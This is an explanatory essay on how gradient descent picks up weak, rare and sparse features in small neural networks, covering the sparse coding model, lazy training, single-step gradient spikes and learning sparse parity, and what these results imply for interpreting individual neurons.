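# How gradient descent learns rare, sparse features, and what this implies for interpreting neurons

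## Neurons, features and sparse data

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent uses examples to set the weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that most reduces the network's errors. Nobody designs the resulting internal structure, so researchers who want to explain how a trained network works have to reconstruct it afterwards. This branch of AI research is called interpretability, and much of it involves looking for units inside the network that respond to one recognisable property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or the mention of a particular city in a text.

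Whether such units should exist depends on what gradient descent learns from data. Many properties of interest appear in only a few inputs, and even there they are weak compared with everything else in the input. Theorists have studied mathematically which of these weak signals a network learns, in what order, and what its weights look like afterwards. Much of this work concerns small networks and artificial data, where the theorists know the true signals because they put them there.

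### The network and its training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into four components: an architecture, a data set, a task and a learning rule. The simplest architecture with any hidden structure is the two-layer network. Its input x is a list of d numbers. It has m hidden units, or neurons, and neuron i has a weight vector wᵢ, also d numbers long, and a single number bᵢ, its bias. The neuron takes the inner product ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), adds the bias, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which turns negative values into zero. The network's output is a sum over neurons with output weights aᵢ:

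f(x) = a₁ ReLU(⟨w₁, x⟩ + b₁) + … + aₘ ReLU(⟨wₘ, x⟩ + bₘ)

A neuron of this kind is a template with a threshold. The inner product is large when x points along wᵢ, and a negative bias keeps the neuron's output at zero until the inner product is large enough.

Suppose the task is to sort inputs into two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the network predicts the class by the sign of f(x). The logistic loss on one example, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), is close to zero when the prediction is right by a wide margin and grows as the prediction gets worse. Let L be the average loss over the training set. A gradient descent step with learning rate η replaces each weight vector wᵢ by wᵢ − η ∂L/∂wᵢ. This adds to wᵢ a small multiple of every training input on which neuron i is active. The sign of the multiple depends on the label, and its size is largest where the network does worst. At any moment,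 then, a weight vector is its random starting value plus a weighted sum of training inputs (regularisation, if there is any, only shrinks it), and anything the neuron learns to respond to comes from that sum.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analyse a simplified version. They fix every output weight at 1 and pair each neuron with a mirror image, so that f(−x) = −f(x). The hidden weights start as very small Gaussian random numbers. They set the biases by hand rather than by gradient descent, raising the threshold on a schedule, and argue that this imitates the way neurons become active on fewer inputs as a real image classifier trains. This simplifies the proof, though they maintain that the analysis extends to trained biases when the noise takes a suitable form.

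### Inputs built from a few feature directions

The data model in that analysis is the sparse coding model,

x = Mz + ξ.

The columns of the matrix M, written M₁, M₂ and so on, are the feature directions, fixed vectors that are added to the input when their features are present. The vector z holds the strength of every feature in a given input, nearly all of them zero, and ξ is random noise. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the classical problem of recovering z from x when the matrix is known and the errors are small. The problem is harder for a network in training because it receives only x and the label, and the noise may not be small. Allen-Zhu and Li assume that M is square with orthogonal columns of length one, and that the entries of z are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. In their setup, the label is the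 sign of a weighted sum of all the entries of z, with weights of similar size.

Allen-Zhu and Li present their main theorems for the case where about k = d^0.36 of the d possible features are present in each input. If d = 10,000, each input contains about 28 features, and any one feature is present in roughly 0.3% of inputs. A training set of 100,000 examples then contains a given feature about 280 times and a given pair of features together less than once, on average.

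Suppose each present feature has strength +0.19 or −0.19, where 0.19 is 1/√28, so that the feature part of the input, Mz, has length about one. (The model also allows a feature to appear occasionally with much greater strength.) Suppose the noise also has length one. The signal-to-noise ratio of a single feature, which is the size of its component divided by the size of the noise, is then 0.19. But the noise is spread over 10,000 dimensions, so it typically amounts to only 0.01 along any one direction. Somebody who knew the direction Mⱼ could therefore read off feature j, because its component is 19 times the typical noise along that direction.

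A neuron with weight vector Mⱼ and a threshold of about 0.095, half the strength of a present feature, responds when feature j is present with a positive sign. Noise alone would have to exceed nine standard deviations to activate it. An untrained neuron has a random weight vector, here of length one. Its overlap with each feature direction is about 0.01, so feature j changes its inner product by about 0.002, while the other 27 features and the noise together change it by about 0.014. Training has to turn random neurons like this one into feature detectors like the first, without being given Mⱼ.

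The threshold matters as much as the direction. A linear classifier given all 10,000 directions and the correct weights would produce a signal and noise that are both of size about one, because it sums 10,000 small errors. In this example, about a quarter of its labels would be wrong. A network that first discards every reading below 0.095 keeps the features and removes nearly all the noise. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a network of exactly this form, with one pair of neurons per feature direction, as the solution they want training to reach.

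Assuming that features occur independently is a strong assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. This point concerns a second use of the same equation, in which x is the vector of activations inside a trained network and the goal is to find the directions that make it up. How well the equation fits real data in either use is an empirical question.

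### Sparse, rare, and dependent on few coordinates

An input is sparse if it contains few of the possible features, and a feature is rare if few inputs contain it. Zennaro and Chen (2016) call these properties population sparsity and lifetime sparsity in *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering*. The worked example has both, since features must be rare on average when every input is sparse. If every input contains 28 of 10,000 possible features, the average feature appears in 0.28% of inputs.

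That is only the average, though. Suppose 18 features appear in every input and another 10 are drawn at random from the remaining 9,982. Every input still has 28 features, so is just as sparse as before, but 18 features are now universal and each of the others appears in only 0.1% of inputs. Rare features can also occur in dense data. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a modelling study of the visual cortex, notes that sparseness across inputs and sparseness within each input are surprisingly poorly correlated for some coding schemes.

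The literature on neural networks uses "sparsity" loosely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generate artificial inputs in which each feature is zero with probability S, and call S the sparsity. Strictly, S measures how rare each feature is. They mostly give all features the same S, so the inputs are sparse too and the loose usage causes no problem, but such results don't necessarily carry over to data where some features are a thousand times more common than others.

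Theorists also call functions sparse, in a different sense. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) uses the term for targets that depend on a small, unknown subset of the input's coordinates. The standard example is the sparse parity, which *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) studies. Every coordinate of x is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a chosen few, say x₃ · x₇₀ · x₄₁₂ out of 10,000. The inputs are fully dense, since no coordinate is ever zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, by contrast, each input is sparse but the label depends on all 10,000 entries of z.

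### Three meanings of "feature"

So far, "feature" has meant something in the data, whose direction is a column of M. Allen-Zhu and Li also use the word for a neuron's weight vector, so the features a network has learned are the directions in which its weight vectors point. This usage extends to deeper networks, where each layer's input is the previous layer's activation vector, so a weight vector is a direction in activation space. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" in a third sense, for a concept that a person can name, such as "dog snout" or "written in French".

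The ambiguity of "feature" is well known. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace it to a confusion between the vehicle of a representation (the neuron or direction that carries it) and its content (the thing in the world that it represents). Even when the word refers only to the vehicle, it has several meanings, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and circuit components among them. Some definitions combine vehicle and content. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a feature is a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a given concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition is reasonable for finding features in a network, but it assumes the correspondence between structure and concept that a theory of learning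 would have to explain. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a learned feature among the field's open problems.

As a working definition, Elhage and colleagues took a feature to be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They decided against defining features as properties that humans understand, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised. They concede that their definition is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem here, because whether gradient descent dedicates neurons to properties is the question to be answered.

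The question is when a trained weight vector lines up with a feature direction of the data, and when that direction also matches a named concept. Theorems about the sparse coding model can help explain the first match, but they cannot establish the second. The theorist chooses the columns of M, and in real data a direction that recurs and predicts the label might be a texture or a quirk of the camera. A convincing name does not establish the match with a concept either. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical study of feature extraction in language models, argues that being able to label a learned feature does not show that the label captures the feature's role in the computation.

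A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, using overlapping directions. Polysemanticity and superposition often occur together, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example of the first without the second. Two features start on perpendicular axes, one neuron each. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular, so there is no superposition. The worked example above has exactly as many orthogonal feature directions as input dimensions, so the data do not force superposition, and if its neurons turn out to be polysemantic, that must have another cause.

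### Lazy training and feature learning

None of this arises unless the hidden weights move. A network can fit its training data almost perfectly while every weight stays very near its random starting value, because a great many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this lazy training. Write θ for all the weights together and θ₀ for their starting values. In the lazy regime the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the start,

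f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) depends on the random initialization and doesn't change during training, so training only fits a linear model on top of a random description of the input. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), measures how similar two inputs are under that description and determines the result of training. In the worked example, a lazy neuron would still have an overlap of about 0.01 with every feature direction after training, however accurate the network had become.

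Which regime a network falls into depends largely on scale. Chizat and colleagues compare how fast a gradient step changes the loss with how fast it changes the gradient of the output. For squared loss, training is lazy when

‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖²

is much smaller than one, where f₀ is the initial output, y the target, and Df₀ and D²f₀ the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by a factor α divides this quantity by about α, provided the initial output is close to zero. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights quadruples the output, so large starting weights have the same effect. This is why theories of feature learning start from small ones. Width matters through the same quantity. If the output carries a factor 1/√m, a network with m neurons becomes lazy as m grows; with a factor 1/m it does not. *Six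 Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) likewise stresses that infinite width does not by itself imply laziness.

Chizat and colleagues showed the difference by training a "student" network with 20 neurons on 15 points in the plane, labelled by a "teacher" network with three neurons. The student's neurons moved to the teacher's three directions when the starting weights were small, but barely moved when they were large. Both students reached nearly zero training loss, so the loss could not be used to tell which network had anything in its neurons to interpret. With 1,000 training points in 100 dimensions, error on new data rose with the size of the starting weights.

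Chizat and colleagues then trained two standard image classifiers, VGG-11 and a ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network normally and with its output scaled up ten million times to force laziness. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% with normal training to 61.7% with lazy training for VGG-11, and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the ResNet. The gap probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by keeping features fixed. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a poorly conditioned linear problem, and they cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. Even that is well below 90%, which makes laziness an unlikely explanation of why ordinary image classifiers work.

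In feature learning, by contrast, the hidden weights move far from their starting values and take on structure from the data. Simon and colleagues report that researchers debate the definition and agree only that the hidden activations on a given input must change during training. Activations can change without any neuron coming to match anything in the data. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a stronger result for their model, that the trained weight vectors end up nearly orthogonal to their starting values, and they observe a similar turn away from the starting weights in the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-34. Large language models may train in both ways at different stages. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a trained model to a new task, happens in a nearly linear regime. If so, most of the structure in a fine-tuned model's neurons would date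 from the original training run.

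## How a gradient step detects a weak feature

Feature learning starts from random weight vectors, so their initial overlap with any feature direction is also random. The first gradient step is simple enough to work out by hand, and doing so shows how the overlap improves.

### The gradient as an average

For the two-layer network with logistic loss, the chain rule says that one step of gradient descent adds to neuron i's weight vector

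η aᵢ · (1/n) Σ gₗ yₗ xₗ,

where the sum runs over the training examples l on which the neuron fires, and gₗ = 1/(1 + e^(yₗ f(xₗ))). The factor gₗ gives more weight to the examples on which the network does worst. With small starting weights the output is close to zero on every example, so gₗ is about 1/2 throughout. What remains, up to a constant, is

(1/n) Σ yₗ xₗ,

the average of label times input, where examples on which the neuron is silent count as zero. The squared and hinge losses give the same average if the initial output is zero. Shi, Wei and Liang, in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, call its infinite-data version the simplified gradient vector and build general guarantees for two-layer networks on it.

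Suppose the unit vector v is a feature direction, and each input with the feature contains +sv if its label is +1 and −sv if its label is −1. Multiplying each input by its label turns every occurrence into +sv, so a hundred occurrences add up to 100sv. The noise points in an unrelated direction in each example, even after multiplying by the label, so most of it cancels in the sum.

### Signal against noise

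We assume for now that the neuron fires on every example. A feature of strength s that appears in a fraction p of the examples then contributes p·s to the average, all of it in the direction v.

If the noise in each example is an independent random vector in d dimensions, with length σ and no preferred direction, then the sum over n examples has length about σ√n, because the squared lengths add and the cross terms average to zero. Dividing by n gives the mean noise vector, whose length is about σ/√n. Its squared length is spread evenly across the d dimensions on average, so its component along any one direction is only about σ/√(dn).

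If p = 0.01, s = σ = 1 and d = n = 10,000, the feature occurs in 100 examples and contributes 0.01 to the average. The noise contributes 0.0001 along any single direction chosen in advance, so the feature's contribution is 100 times larger. But the total length of the noise is 0.01, the same as the feature's contribution, so the average points 45 degrees away from v (a cosine of 0.71).

A neuron whose weights equalled this average would still detect the feature very well. In a new input, the feature would shift the neuron's inner product by 0.01, while the noise would shift it by only about 0.00014, because the noise in the input is unrelated to the noise in the weights. The neuron would respond about 70 times more strongly to the feature than to the noise, even though half of the squared length of its weight vector is unrelated to the feature.

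Changing p and n, with everything else fixed, gives the following.

| p | n | Examples with the feature | Feature, p·s | Total noise, σ/√n | Feature ÷ noise along one direction | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
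| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.71 |

A feature ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many examples to reach the same cosine, and so ten times as many occurrences (1,000 instead of 100), because the examples without it still add noise. If a neuron fired only on the 100 examples containing the feature, the other examples would add no noise, and the feature's contribution would be ten times the total noise. So a neuron that becomes slightly selective for the feature gets a less noisy average at the next step.

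### What the sketch leaves out

A random neuron with zero bias fires on about half of the inputs, and a weak feature hardly affects which half. Losing the other half of the inputs halves the feature's contribution but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so the cosine in the main example falls from 0.71 to 0.58.

The feature's correlation with the label matters more than how common or strong the feature is. If the feature's sign agrees with the label in a fraction (1 + c)/2 of its occurrences, its contribution shrinks to c·p·s. At c = 0 the contribution is zero, and the network can learn the feature only through other mechanisms.

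Real data also contain more than one feature, and the average includes every feature that correlates with the label. In the earlier worked example, 28 of 10,000 features are present at a time. The label depends about equally on every feature, so any one of them agrees with the label only about 57.5% of the time. With 100,000 examples, the average has a cosine of nearly 0.9 with the weighted sum of all the feature directions. Its cosine with any single feature direction is about 0.01, which is what a random vector would have, so the step has not separated out any individual feature.

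The sketch also simplifies the noise in two ways. First, it assumes that the noise has no preferred direction, though it may have one. If the noise's standard deviation along one direction were 1 instead of 0.01, its component along that direction would match the feature's 0.01. Second, the sketch ignores that a network can use the noise that doesn't cancel to memorise individual training examples.

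Finally, gradient descent adds the update to the starting weights. The size of the step determines whether the detected direction then dominates a neuron's weights or is negligible next to their random starting values.

### The spike that one step adds

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem based on this kind of calculation in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*. Their inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The labels come from a fixed target function plus noise, the loss is the squared error, and the activation function is smooth with an average output of zero and a nonzero average slope. The number of examples n, the dimension d and the number of neurons m all grow in proportion. They keep the output weights at random values, take one gradient step on the hidden weights, then fit the output weights to fresh data by ridge regression, a form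 of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

In this setting, β takes the place of v, where β is the unit vector along which the target's best linear approximation increases. No feature here is present in only some inputs. The inputs vary no more along β than along any other direction, so β cannot be found without the labels.

Ba and colleagues prove that the gradients of all the neurons, stacked into a matrix, are very nearly a matrix of rank one. Every neuron moves along the same vector, the average of label times input over the whole training set, by an amount proportional to its own output weight. For this first step, which examples a neuron fires on makes almost no difference. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, restate the limiting cosine between this vector and β as

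h / √(h² + (d/n) τ²),

where h is the slope of the linear approximation and τ² is the average squared label, including label noise. This is the formula behind the last column of the table, with h in place of p·s and τ√d in place of σ. For a noiseless linear target with as many examples as dimensions it gives 0.71 again.

The effect shows up in the singular values of the weight matrix, which measure how strongly its rows share particular directions. For random weights they fill a continuous band. A direction that many neurons share can produce one singular value outside the band, called a spike. Let c now stand for the average slope of the activation function, and ignore label noise. Ba and colleagues find that the spike appears only if

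t = c η √(h² + τ² d/n)

exceeds (m/d)^(1/4). Below that threshold the leading singular vector has no overlap with β in the limit, even though the update itself does. Take a linear target with h = τ = 1, as many neurons as dimensions, and four examples per dimension. The update has a cosine of 0.89 with β, and a spike emerges once cη passes 0.89 (the two numbers coincide by accident). At cη = 2 the spike's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with β, slightly worse than the update because the random starting weights blur it.

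That result is for a step size that stays fixed as the network grows. Each neuron then barely moves, and its overlap with β remains of the same order as the overlap it had by chance. Inspecting the neurons one at a time would reveal nothing, though the matrix as a whole contains a clear direction. Ba and colleagues prove that, for odd activation functions, refitting the output weights after this step gives a lower error than with untrained hidden weights. But the refitted network can't outperform the best linear model of the raw input.

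With a step size that grows like √m, every neuron moves by an amount comparable to its starting length, and this limit can fail to hold. If the target and activation are both the error function, an S-shaped curve, the test error falls in proportion to d/n. For a hyperbolic tangent, they prove an advantage over a broad class of kernel methods, given enough examples per dimension. They stress that the advantage depends on the pairing of target and activation, and that even a target that depends on only one direction will generally take more than one step to learn.

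Moniri and colleagues studied step sizes between these two. When the step size grows like n^α, the matrix of neuron activations has one spike for α below 1/4, two for α between 1/4 and 1/3, and more as α approaches 1/2. The extra spikes correspond to the square, cube and higher powers of the input's component along the same detected direction. A larger step thus lets the network fit a more complicated function of that direction, but it doesn't find a new one.

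The assumption furthest from real data is that inputs vary equally in every direction. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, drop it and let the inputs vary much more along one direction than the rest. The gradient is then often close to rank two. One part follows the correlation between the inputs and the network's errors, and the other follows the direction in which the inputs vary most. If the variance in that direction is large enough, the second part dominates, and the step moves the weights towards a prominent property of the inputs that may have little to do with the label. They also find that ReLU weakens the label-driven part compared with smooth activation functions. The fact that a direction stands out in a network's weights early in training is therefore weak evidence that it helps with the task.

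### Targets with several directions

If all neurons move along one vector, a single step can't distinguish two directions that both matter. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, show how one step can find several such directions if given more examples. Their target is a polynomial of degree q in r unknown directions, with r much smaller than d, and the inputs are again Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Before training, they subtract the best linear fit from the labels, which removes the correlation that Ba and colleagues rely on.

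Now it matters which examples a neuron fires on. For a ReLU neuron with weight vector w, the average of label times input over the half of the inputs on which it fires is, to leading order,

Hw / √(2π),

where H is the target's average Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The target doesn't change outside its r directions, so Hw lies within the space they span, and different neurons get different vectors in that space. Damian and colleagues assume that H has rank r, which ensures that the neurons together cover all of it.

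The signal is small because a random w overlaps any relevant direction by only about 1/√d. The sampling noise in the average has length about √(d/n), as before, since a Gaussian input has length about √d. The signal exceeds this noise once n passes d². Their full result requires about d²r + d·r^q examples, compared with d^q for methods with fixed features. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and q = 4, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about two million examples, compared with a trillion for fixed features.

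The training procedure uses weight decay, a term that shrinks the weights, to erase their starting values completely in the first step. It then draws new random biases and trains only the output weights. The resulting weight vectors are close to Hw for random w, so they are random vectors within the relevant space. If the target depends on two directions u₁ and u₂, a typical neuron contains a random mixture of both, and nothing in the theorem makes a neuron align with either one alone. Because the network has already learned the relevant space, a second task that depends on the same directions needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with d.

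Their experiments agree with the theory, but they used only ten dimensions, which is a limited test of a claim about how sample counts grow with dimension. The target was a fourth-degree polynomial that depends on one direction. Random features and the neural tangent kernel learned only the quadratic part, which left half of the target's variance unexplained. The excess error of the network trained by their procedure dropped abruptly to almost zero.

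Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) connect the two results in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*. They prove that a single step with n proportional to d can find only one direction, and that finding several in one step takes at least on the order of d² examples. Directions with a still weaker signal in the labels require the number of examples to grow as a higher power of d.

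Taking more steps can reduce the batch size needed. Consider the target x₁ + x₁x₂. At first, only x₁ correlates with the label. Neurons that learn x₁ then fire mainly when it is positive, and on those inputs the label also correlates with x₂. The average of the label times x₂ is about 0.80 there, compared with zero over all inputs. Dandi and colleagues prove that batches proportional to d, fresh at each step, are sufficient to learn this kind of staircase. For x₁ + x₂x₃, learning x₁ doesn't make x₂ or x₃ easier to detect, so extra steps of this kind don't help.

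In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026), Moniri and Hassani extend the analysis to a second step in networks about as wide as the input. If the two step sizes grow like m^α₁ and m^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the number of spikes that correspond to learned directions is α₂/(1/2 − α₁), rounded down. For example, α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45 give two such spikes. They also find that reusing the first batch for the second step can reveal directions with no linear correlation to the label, which a fresh batch cannot do.

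### Patterns among background patterns

All of these theorems concern dense Gaussian inputs. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, analyse a model much closer to sparse coding. There are D possible patterns, which are the orthogonal columns of a matrix M, and each input is the sum of the patterns present in it. The label depends only on how many of the k relevant patterns are present. The rest are background patterns, which occur independently with the same probability and are the only noise. The two classes are equally common, and every relevant pattern has the same covariance γ with the label.

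The first gradient step gives each relevant pattern a component proportional to γ, which corresponds to p·s, and each background pattern a component close to zero. The background components arise because background patterns influence whether the neuron fires. They don't come from limited data, since the analysis uses the exact average over the data distribution. Each one is small, but when inputs contain many background patterns, together they can overwhelm the signal, as the total noise can in the sketch. The second step corrects this because the weights now have smaller background components, so background patterns influence the neuron's firing less and contribute less to the next average.

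The neurons converge on the equally weighted sum of all k relevant patterns. This is the right direction for the task because the label depends on a count, but each neuron then responds to every relevant pattern, so its response can't be used to identify any particular one.

Shi, Wei and Liang prove that the trained network can reach any desired error, whereas a linear model on features chosen before seeing the data would have to be exponentially large in k to do the same. Their proof requires the network's width to be at least of order k¹², which for k = 5 is about 244 million neurons, ignoring constants. Their simulation with k = 5 needed only 300, so the theorem is much more useful for explaining the mechanism than for estimating the width needed in practice.

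In that simulation, inputs had 500 dimensions and 100 possible patterns, and the training set had 50,000 examples. The label was +1 if an odd number of the five relevant patterns was present. In half the inputs, each relevant pattern was present or absent at random. In the other half, all five were present or all five were absent, and only this half gave individual patterns any correlation with the label. In the control, Shi, Wei and Liang kept the labelling rule but removed this structure by including each pattern in each input according to an independent coin flip.

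| Method | Test accuracy | Highest cosine of a neuron with the sum of relevant patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 100% | 0.997 |
| Hidden weights frozen after two steps | 100% | 0.997 |
| Hidden weights frozen after one step | 52.2% | 0.848 |
| Neural tangent kernel | 86.4% | – |
| Random features | 76.0% | 0.114 |
| Fully trained network, structure removed | 52.0% | 0.253 |

Without the structure, the network still fitted its training data perfectly but did little better than guessing on new data. The inputs were still sums of the same patterns, and the label was still the same function of them. But individual patterns no longer had the correlation with the label that a gradient step measures.

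After one step, accuracy was only 52.2%, and it was no higher on the training data. A neuron with a cosine of 0.848 should be able to recognise the all-present and all-absent inputs, and a classifier that did this and guessed on the others would score about 75%. Something besides the direction of the weights probably held this classifier back, perhaps their very small size after one step.

The proof that removing structure makes learning hard also gives only a weak bound at this scale. It applies to algorithms that learn from approximate averages over the data, and shows that they need either many averages or very precise ones. For 100 patterns with five relevant, the bound is only about 211, which an ordinary training run easily exceeds. The control is good evidence that the correlation matters here, but the theorem doesn't explain why learning failed in this experiment.

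A second labelling rule supports the same reading. Shi, Wei and Liang used 30 relevant patterns and gave the label +1 when between 20 and 30 of them were present. Removing the structure, which here meant lowering the probability of each relevant pattern from 2/3 to 1/2, did no harm: test accuracy stayed at 100%, and the best neuron reached a cosine of 0.965. With this rule, each pattern still makes the label +1 more likely when all the patterns are independent. (Only about 5% of inputs are then positive, so the cosine is more informative than the accuracy.)

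Each pattern in these simulations appears in about half of the inputs or more, so none is rare. The difficulty comes from the number of background patterns. The experiments therefore test whether correlations accumulate and irrelevant components cancel, but they do not test the dependence on p.

Shi, Wei and Liang also looked for the effect in real images. They trained a network with 50 neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its weight vectors gradually formed two clusters. They then trained a ResNet-18 with twice the usual number of filters to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. For one filter, they averaged the gradients over each of the first three blocks of ten steps. The cosine similarities between the three averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.75, compared with about 0.01 for random vectors of the same dimension, so the gradient pushed the filter in a consistent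 direction from the start. However, they chose this filter because it ended up near the centre of a cluster, and other filters may have had less consistent gradients.

To test the role of input structure in real data, Shi, Wei and Liang trained a "teacher" network on real images, used it to label a mixture of those images and random Gaussian inputs, and trained a "student" on the mixture. On CIFAR-10, the student learned the photographs about as well as a network trained on the original data, but learned the Gaussian inputs more slowly and less accurately. The difference was smaller for handwritten digits. The teacher's labels could be a more complicated function on random noise than on photographs. They limited the teacher's size to reduce that risk, but acknowledge that the method is imperfect. Gaussian inputs also differ from photographs in many ways besides the correlation of individual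 patterns with the label.

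## Features that leave no trace in simple correlations

A gradient step finds a feature direction through its correlation with the label. Some labels depend only on a combination of coordinates, none of which correlates with the label by itself. Gradient descent can still learn many of these labels, but usually much more slowly, and the loss shows little sign of progress beforehand.

### Parity

In a sparse parity, the label y is the product of k hidden coordinates among n random signs (+1 or −1). For n = 3, k = 2 and y = x₁x₂, there are eight equally likely inputs.

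| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y = x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | 3 |
| + | + | − | + | 1 |
| + | − | + | − | 1 |
| − | + | + | − | 1 |
| + | − | − | − | −1 |
| − | + | − | − | −1 |
| − | − | + | + | −1 |
| − | − | − | + | −3 |

Each coordinate agrees with the label in exactly four of the eight rows. The average of label times input is therefore zero in every coordinate, so it doesn't distinguish x₁ from x₃, which has no influence on the label. For larger k, knowing some of the relevant coordinates doesn't help either, because the product of any wrong set of coordinates agrees with the label half the time, even if the set is only one coordinate away from the right one.

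The data still contain enough information to identify the correct set. For n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 20 examples are usually enough. The difficulty is computational, because an algorithm that uses only noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent largely does, needs on the order of nᵏ such averages.

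### How a threshold reveals the hidden bits

A ReLU neuron with weights (1, 1, 1) and no bias fires only on the first four rows of the table. Over those rows, label times input adds up to (2, 2, −2), and dividing by all eight rows gives (1/4, 1/4, −1/4). If the neuron's output weight is positive, the next step increases its weights on the two hidden bits and reduces its weight on the third. This correlation is absent from the data as a whole and appears only because the neuron's threshold excludes the other four rows.

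Each component of the gradient is the correlation between the neuron's firing pattern and the label multiplied by one input bit. The label is a product of k hidden bits. Multiplying it by a hidden bit cancels that bit, because its square is 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1. The correlation with such a product is called a Fourier coefficient of the firing pattern. With three bits, the components differ only in sign. With five bits and a hidden pair, they are 3/16 for the hidden bits and −1/16 for the others. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues call this difference in size a Fourier gap.

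For a neuron that fires when most of its n input coordinates are positive, the coefficients of order k − 1 exceed those of order k + 1 by an amount proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting a gap of size γ takes about 1/γ² examples, so detecting this one takes about n^(k−1). For n = 101 and k = 4, ignoring constants, the gap is about 0.001 and detecting it takes about a million examples.

Barak and colleagues build on this to prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity. Their proof requires even k, specially chosen starting weights of ±1, and batches of at least nᵏ examples. With batches that large, the hidden coordinates emerge in a single step. They couldn't prove the same for ordinary random starting weights or small batches, although both worked in their experiments.

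### A flat loss and moving weights

Those experiments covered 15 network configurations, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sinusoidal activation functions, and a network that multiplies k linear functions together. Barak and colleagues tried every combination of n = 10, 20, 30 and k = 2, 3, 4, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of starting weights and three losses. In every case, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one of four learning rates. Simplified versions of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

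In nearly all configurations, the error stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then fell abruptly to zero. The exceptions were two-layer networks with polynomial activations and 100 or 1,000 neurons, whose error declined from the start. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that increased with both k and n.

Several observations suggest that the weights don't wander at random until they reach a solution, although such a blind search would also produce a flat curve followed by a sudden drop. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different examples took similar times, so the starting weights mattered more than chance during the search. The probability that random starting weights are close to a correct solution also shrinks exponentially in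 n, and is much too small to explain the observed times.

Barak and colleagues analyse the multiplying network exactly in a special case. Each of its k linear functions reads a separate block of N = n/k coordinates, and each block contains one hidden bit. All weights start at 1. Only the weights on the hidden bits have a nonzero average gradient, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1. For k = 3, this gives dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t).

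The weight on the hidden bit grows throughout training, but accuracy barely improves until the weight is comparable to the noise from the irrelevant coordinates. If N = 10,000, that noise has size about 100 in each block. By t = 0.5, halfway through training, the weight has only doubled from 1 to 2, which is still negligible. The error doesn't fall to 49% until t = 0.97, when the weight reaches about 35. It then drops to nearly zero in the last 3% of the training time.

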